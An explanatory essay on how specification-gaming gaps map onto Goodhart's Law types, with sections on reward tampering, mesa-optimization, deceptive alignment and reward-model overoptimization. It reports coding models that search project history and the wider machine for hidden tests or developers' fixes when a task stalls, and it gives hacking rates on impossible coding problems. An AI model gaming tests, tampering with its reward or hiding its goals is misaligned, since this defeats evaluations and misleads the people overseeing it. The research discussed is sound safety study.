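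It works less well for training. Demski observed that researchers often use reinforcement learning "offline", to produce an effective agent, and don't much care how the agent performs along the way. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 agents in Rocks and Diamonds and keeps the one with the highest U. Most of them deliver up to three diamonds, but one has stumbled on the reward word and scores 8, so the developer keeps it. That agent used control to change W within its own run, but the developer only selected a high score. On Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, a regulator who selects without intervening gets a regressional or extremal effect. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart was that it should go away when one samples a world with a high proxy value instead of acting to raise the proxy. Here the developer is sampling, but the problem remains because some of the sampled runs already contain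 tampering.

Demski himself had doubts about extending the four types this far. In a discussion with Manheim, he tentatively proposed using Goodhart's Law only for selection, except perhaps in the causal case. The score a selection process uses can be compared with the score its designers wanted, but a controller may have no explicit score inside it, so an observer has to guess what it is "trying" to do before calling anything a proxy. He added that he had never been comfortable classing *wireheading*, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal, as any of the four types. The term recalls experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it and forgot to eat and sleep. DeepMind's 2018 framework used "wireheading" for part of what Krakovna and Kumar call tampering.

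After Manheim replied, Demski backed off from the claim that the categories should not apply to controllers, though he still thought applying them there was more complicated. He suggested that wireheading only makes sense when the agent has partial access to the true value and severs that connection. He did not say that wireheading fits one of the four types after all, but his description is close to the causal type, because an agent that makes the reward count rocks instead of diamonds cuts the arrow from U* to U. He had called his first thoughts vague and only weakly endorsed them, so they are more a reason for caution about the causal label than an argument against it.

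### A coding model looks for the answer

Language models that write software now provide less artificial cases. Developers train and test them on real programming problems, using hidden tests to check whether the model has succeeded. U is passing the tests, and U* is usually a correct program. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, lists several known ways to get the reward without solving the problem. A model that writes code to recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers is gaming, because it exploits a poor proxy without changing it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes this as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. A model that deletes or rewrites the tests that determine its score is tampering.

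Published hacking rates don't necessarily separate the two. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the model's system card, the model hacked 37.5 percent of the time, or 20 percent when the prompt discouraged it. The rates for the earlier Opus 4.6 were 45 and 37.5 percent. We would need to know what the models did in each run to apply Krakovna and Kumar's scheme.

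Gui gave each model three attempts at 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects. The projects' developers had long since fixed each problem, so a correct answer existed somewhere. Gui blocked network access, removed the later history from the project files and let the models read but not change anything. Nearly every model still looked for the answer. They typically made an honest attempt first and, when it stalled, searched the project's history. Some went on to search its underlying storage, and then searched the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks they learned the habit in training environments where the answer had been left accessible.

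The models could not alter the tests, so this was not tampering with the score. A model that found the hidden tests could have written code to fit them, which would be gaming. Whether copying the developers' fix is also gaming depends on U*. If the designer only wants working software, a copy would be fine, and U and U* would agree. If the designer wants to train or measure the ability to work out a fix, a copy would pass the tests without showing that ability. Gui takes the second view, although he counts reproducing a fix remembered from training as honest. On that view, the behaviour is closer to gaming than to tampering, and the attempt failed in this experiment because the answer was not there.

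The case still has the causal structure that Krakovna and Kumar reserve for tampering. Access to a leaked answer takes the place of W and, like ability, leads to passing the tests. In the training environments that Gui suspects, the leak would also be an implementation flaw, because someone copied a project and failed to remove its later history. The design–implementation gap and the causal type therefore both cover cases in which the agent does not alter the scoring.

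## Revision, reception and later work, 2019 to 2026

A system can misbehave even if its designer states the right objective and the code computes it correctly, because the system still has to learn what to do. Krakovna and Kumar put such failures in the last gap, between the implementation and revealed specifications, and treat them as robustness problems. One example is unsafe exploration. Suppose a cleaning robot loses 100 points whenever it falls down the stairs. If it starts out knowing nothing about stairs, it will probably fall a few times before it learns to avoid them, even though the penalty is correct.

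It seems right that the exploration gap has no Goodhart type. The robot falls because it has learned too little, and more training would probably help.

### Objectives that a system learns

Krakovna and Kumar later revised the post to put another problem, mesa-optimization, in this gap. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, including Garrabrant. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through options, such as plans, for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A training procedure is therefore an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of a network. The trained network might also run a search of its own, which would make it a *mesa-optimizer*. Programmers specify the *base objective* used in training, but the *mesa-objective* is whatever objective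 happened to produce good results.

For example, an agent might earn a point for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that learned to look for red things will walk to the red objects.

The reward and the code in this maze were both correct. Krakovna and Kumar revised their mapping because mesa-optimization can arise during learning even when, as here, the implementation specification matches the ideal one. They moved mesa-optimization out of the design–implementation gap, where the cause would be an error in the code. Hubinger and colleagues also describe this kind of mismatch as a robustness problem.

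A mesa-objective differs from a revealed specification. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one can attribute an objective to any system from its behaviour, even to a bottle cap, whose objective would be to behave like a bottle cap. A mesa-objective has to be represented inside the system, and behaviour may not show what it is. Suppose the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp lights ten seconds later. A system that maximises button presses will behave exactly like one that maximises lamplight.

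### The four Goodhart types one level down

In the revised post, Krakovna and Kumar also suggest treating mesa-optimization as a specification problem one level down. The training procedure takes the designer's place, the base objective becomes U*, and the mesa-objective becomes U. They then match four kinds of misalignment from Hubinger and colleagues' paper to the four Goodhart types.

| Kind of misalignment | How it works | Goodhart type |
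| --- | --- | --- |
| Approximate | The network cannot represent the base objective exactly, so it learns something close | Regressional |
| Side-effect | A robot maximises how often it sweeps a dusty floor, which keeps the floor clean in training. Later it scatters the dust so that it can sweep again | Extremal |
| Instrumental | A robot maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training the easiest source is the floor, but later it finds the soil in a potted plant | Causal |
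| Deceptive | A capable system with a different objective behaves as if it were aligned | Adversarial |

Instrumental alignment fits the vacuum cleaner example best. Cleaning the floor puts dust in the vacuum cleaner, so the causal arrow runs from U* to U, and the soil is the W that raises U by another route. For the sweeping robot, the arrow runs from U to U*, because sweeping makes the floor clean. Its proxy fails only when the robot can scatter the dust, so the extremal label is reasonable. Neither robot changes its own objective or the data behind it, so causal Goodhart one level down need not involve tampering.

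The regressional match has the same weakness as the one in the top gap, since the network's approximation error may be systematic.

In the deceptive case, the mesa-objective is the system's own goal, W, and the proxy is the training score, which the system exploits. In the other three kinds, the mesa-objective is itself the proxy. The deceptive case resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial misalignment, where an agent knows what the regulator will select on and acts first.

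In *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Grue_Slinky called the examples of mesa-optimization "mostly adversarial", whereas Krakovna and Kumar apply "adversarial" only to deception. Both positions are defensible, because it is unclear whether a misaligned network counts as a second actor, just as it is unclear whether an agent that flips a reward tile does.

The mapping omits what Hubinger and colleagues call *suboptimality alignment*, in which a system behaves well only because it makes mistakes. They imagine a robot that minimises the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning up dirt destroys it. The robot cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. In another example, a system knows only a simple strategy, which happens to suit the designer, and later discovers a complicated one that doesn't. This second example could be extremal, because it resembles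 the boat race, where a weak search finds only how to finish the course and a stronger one finds the strategy of circling. The robot example is harder to classify.

Manheim tentatively proposed another way to divide these failures, by comparing the mesa-optimizer with the base optimizer that produced it. The mesa-optimizer may be capable enough to get around the base optimizer's model of the world. It may use a simpler model and make an error that the base optimizer would have avoided. Or the two may have different goals or models. If one controls temperature by a thermometer on the wall and the other by a thermometer on the floor, they can fail to cooperate even though both are "optimising temperature". Manheim's cases also compare how capable the two optimizers are, whereas Krakovna and Kumar's types describe how the proxy fails.

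### Outer and inner alignment

In a comment on the post, Hubinger welcomed the mapping and connected it with a distinction from his own paper. *Outer alignment* means making the base objective match what the programmers intend, and *inner alignment* means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. He equated outer alignment with the ideal–design gap. He first equated inner alignment with the whole design–revealed gap, then suggested that it was only part of that gap because it concerns only mesa-optimizers.

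One of the post's authors agreed about inner alignment but thought tampering was also an outer alignment problem, because it results from flaws in the implementation of the base objective. On this view, outer alignment would extend to the running code.

The disagreement depends on what counts as the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues define it as whatever criterion the base optimizer uses to choose between systems. In Rocks and Diamonds, training would prefer an agent that pushed the reward word to one that delivered the diamonds, so the criterion is the number that the program computes. This supports counting tampering as an outer alignment problem. But their paper also describes outer alignment as matching the *specified* loss function to the intended goal, and the designer specified a reward for diamonds, which supports Hubinger's comment.

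Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who later joined DeepMind, summarised the post for a newsletter in December 2019. He assigned the first three gaps to outer alignment and treated inner alignment as only part of the last one. This matches the revised text, so Krakovna and Kumar had probably revised the post by then.

Shah's summary also differs from the post on extremal failures. He describes a proxy that no longer correlates with the model specification, whereas Krakovna and Kumar compare the proxy with U*. On Shah's reading, if the formalism cannot express that a vase is broken, a broken vase can only be a failure of the top gap, which makes it regressional. This makes the boundary between the gaps clearer, but it labels an error regressional when the error may be systematic.

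### Reception

Few people tested the mapping in public. Two short comments under *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* praised the post, one for connecting different frameworks and the other partly for its diagrams, but neither discussed a particular correspondence. The forum LessWrong later asked its users to reassess posts from 2019. According to the *2019 Review*, which published the results in February 2021, 88 voters evaluated 116 posts. Krakovna and Kumar's post was not among the 15 that the most established users rated highest, but two works it drew on were. The introduction to Hubinger and colleagues' paper came second, and Demski's post on selection and control came eleventh. Voters perhaps cared less about the connections in the mapping than about the ideas it connects.

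In a later retrospective, one of the two authors still endorsed the mapping and said that writing it had clarified both classifications. The concepts that were hard to match were usually the ones the author had found most confusing. The author had hoped readers would propose other matches, and took the low engagement as a sign that connecting different maps of safety problems is less valuable than expected. The low engagement is fair evidence about how useful readers found the exercise, but much weaker evidence about whether the correspondences are right, since hardly anyone checked them.

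Later forum posts that link to the mapping include a research agenda from 2020, a DeepMind job advertisement from 2022 and an introduction to reward misspecification from 2023. Krakovna returned to the idea in May 2023 in a comment on a post about heavy-tailed errors. She suggested that that post's criteria for a good alignment plan could also be used to choose a model specification, with the aim of keeping the approximation error light-tailed. Work from 2025 or 2026 that builds on the mapping is hard to find.

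### Measuring Goodhart effects in language models

Researchers have used Manheim and Garrabrant's four types more than Krakovna and Kumar's mapping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, list Krakovna and Kumar's post among related theoretical work, but use the four types directly to interpret their own results.

Gao and colleagues studied a common way of training language models, in which developers first train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise the language model to score well on it. Measuring how far the reward model departs from people's real preferences takes a great many human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score is U*. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models,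 from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. The score from a smaller model is U.

They raised U in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the behaviour had moved from its starting point by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set U* to zero at the start and found that it rose and then fell along these curves:

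- Best-of-n: U* = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: U* = d(α − β log d)

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first curve peaks at U* = 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. U* falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to 60,000 well.

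They attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They relate α to regressional Goodhart because U rises more steeply than α alone would imply, and they attribute the difference to selection for noise. If the noise is independent of U* and either normal or tightly bounded, regressional Goodhart alone cannot make U* fall. The fall they observed therefore requires another type of Goodhart, or noise with a different distribution, such as a heavy-tailed one.

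These results are a rough check on the mapping. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, a larger reward model is a more expressive formalism, so it should mainly reduce regressional effects. In the reinforcement learning runs, however, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. If Gao and colleagues interpret β correctly, the larger reward models mainly reduced extremal effects. This fits Krakovna and Kumar's doubts about the boundary between the top two gaps.

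The test is not clean, because a larger network may also learn more from the same data, and because both coefficients changed with size in best-of-n sampling. The experiment also leaves out much of the top gap, since the gold model, which stands in for human wishes, is another network of the same general kind. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not capture the difference between people's judgements and what people want.

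Gao and colleagues' account of causal Goodhart differs more sharply from the mapping. They describe it as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising against it will then produce longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in their data. It does not resemble tampering, since the language model does not alter the reward model or its training data. Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions support this reading for best-of-n, which selects among answers without intervening on their length. Reinforcement learning is a less clear case, because it makes the model write longer answers and so comes closer to intervening on length. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the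 proxy deliberately.

The distinction between types did suggest something practical. Developers can collect new judgements and retrain the reward model as they go. If they divide the distance d into k equal stages, and if the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning curve becomes:

U* = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining adds βd log k, so it offsets extremal losses but does not reduce the regressional loss associated with α. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their curves but did not test it, and they note that it cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages. Still, it is close to what Krakovna and Kumar had hoped, that knowing the type of failure would give developers some idea of which fix will help.

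### Goal misgeneralisation and newer classifications

DeepMind's later work on misalignment uses fewer categories. In her overview talks, Krakovna has used two, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, which combine to produce AI systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of advanced AI gives the same two sources of misalignment. *Goal misgeneralisation* means that a system trained on a correct specification remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, like the maze agent that heads for red objects. The term covers mesa-optimizers as well as systems that do not search through plans internally.

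In Krakovna and Kumar's scheme, goal misgeneralisation belongs in the implementation–revealed gap, the one gap without a Goodhart type. Looking one level down gives it a type only in some cases. In a Goodhart effect, optimisation itself breaks the link between goal and proxy, as when the sweeping robot scatters the dust. In the maze, the link between doors and redness broke because somebody painted the doors blue, and it would have broken however hard the agent optimised.

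Other authors have proposed new ways to divide up Goodhart's Law. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz presents a scheme by Justin, a colleague at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, that sorts the causes of Goodhart problems under the three headings in the title. On a natural reading, someone who takes up basketball to grow taller is wrong about structure, someone who fits a straight line to a curve is wrong about the function, and someone who underestimates measurement noise is wrong about randomness. This straight-line error would get the same label whether the designer chose the line carelessly or the formalism allowed nothing else, which avoids the trouble Krakovna and Kumar had with their top two gaps.

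*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies effects by severity and drops the assumption of independent error that El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly relied on. Severity matters most to a developer deciding how far to optimise a proxy. It is less useful for finding the fault, because a badly chosen reward and a reward that the agent can overwrite may be equally harmful but need different repairs.
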